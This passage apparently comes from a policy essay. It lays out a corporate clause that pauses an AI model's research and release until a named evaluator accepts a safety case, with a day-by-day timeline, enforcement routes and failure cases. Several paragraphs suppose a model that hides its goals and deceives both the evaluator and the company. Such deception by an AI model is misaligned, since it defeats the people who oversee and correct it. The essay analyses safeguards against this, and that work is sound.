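Outsiders can check most of the trigger because it depends on whether two documents exist: the evaluator's acceptance and the rival's promise. They cannot see whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, so either the evaluator or the company's head of safety can start the process. The clause can apply without proof that the model is dangerous, as long as nobody has made an acceptable case that it is safe, so it also covers the grey zone that Karnofsky describes.

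If the head of safety sends the notice on day 0, the directors must rule by day 7, and the government and the rivals hear that day. The public hears by day 14. The Center's answer is due by day 37, and the rival should catch up around day 60. The safety work will not be complete until about day 150.

The pause covers research as well as release, unlike Anthropic's hold on Mythos. The evaluator would need the record of computing jobs to check that work described as safety work really was.

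The 90-day notice period is longer than the lead, so the company cannot escape the commitment by amending it once a case has begun. If the period were shorter than the lead, managers could publish a change on day 0 and release the model before the rival arrived. Models already in training are exempt from amendments, so the commitment still holds if the lead turns out to be longer than expected.

The evaluator could enforce the clause by publicizing a breach, the directors by refusing to vote for release, and California's attorney general by seeking a fine. The fine would be small, so the main deterrent would still be damage to the company's reputation. The company could add some legal pressure by describing the clause accurately in its filings to investors, who could sue if the description proved misleading.

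### When the clause meets trouble

Suppose the rival releases its model first, on day 45. The evaluator can buy access and run the listed tests within days, so managers can't end the pause early by calling a weaker model "comparable". The board may then vote. The developer has done 45 of its 150 days of safety work, which on the earlier figures has cut its risk only from 2 to 1.55 per cent.

The board would find it hard to justify release on the grounds of marginal risk, because the suspected danger is hidden goals, not misuse. The directors would have to publish another reason before the model went on sale, for example that falling behind would end the company's influence over the industry. They might also choose a restricted release.

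A stricter clause could remove the exception for dangers of this kind and require the company to finish all five months. That promise would be more valuable, but the company's board would be less likely to adopt or keep it. It might also increase the total danger if the rival became more reckless while ahead.

If the government has not answered by day 37, the company briefs members of Congress and the pause continues. The board cannot treat silence as permission, because an unanswered letter is not one of the two conditions for resuming. But the clause cannot delay the rival. The company faces the same vote as before at around day 60, even though it has asked for a common test, warned everyone it can and waited. Under Amodei's second or fifth principle, by contrast, an agency could hold back both models.

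The most common problem would probably be a dispute over the evidence. Suppose the evaluator thinks the model is hiding its goals, but the company's managers have found a second organisation that blames a badly designed test. Under the clause, the pause continues, because the named evaluator has not accepted the safety argument and the managers cannot replace that evaluator with a friendlier one. They can publish the second opinion, and the evaluator may change its mind.

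The company also risks never satisfying its evaluator. Anthropic's grey zone over biological weapons lasted more than nine months, over four times the hypothetical developer's lead, so the rival's release would usually end the pause before the evidence was clear. If the evaluator was wrong, the company would lose about two months of sales of one model while still selling its older ones.

The evaluator could also make the opposite mistake. If Westover and Sheffield are right about how little current tests reveal, the evaluator might accept a safety argument for a model that was deceiving both it and the company, and the company would release the model with the evaluator's approval. The company could reduce that danger by requiring the evaluator to publish a list of what it could not test, and by having the board read the list before allowing the release.
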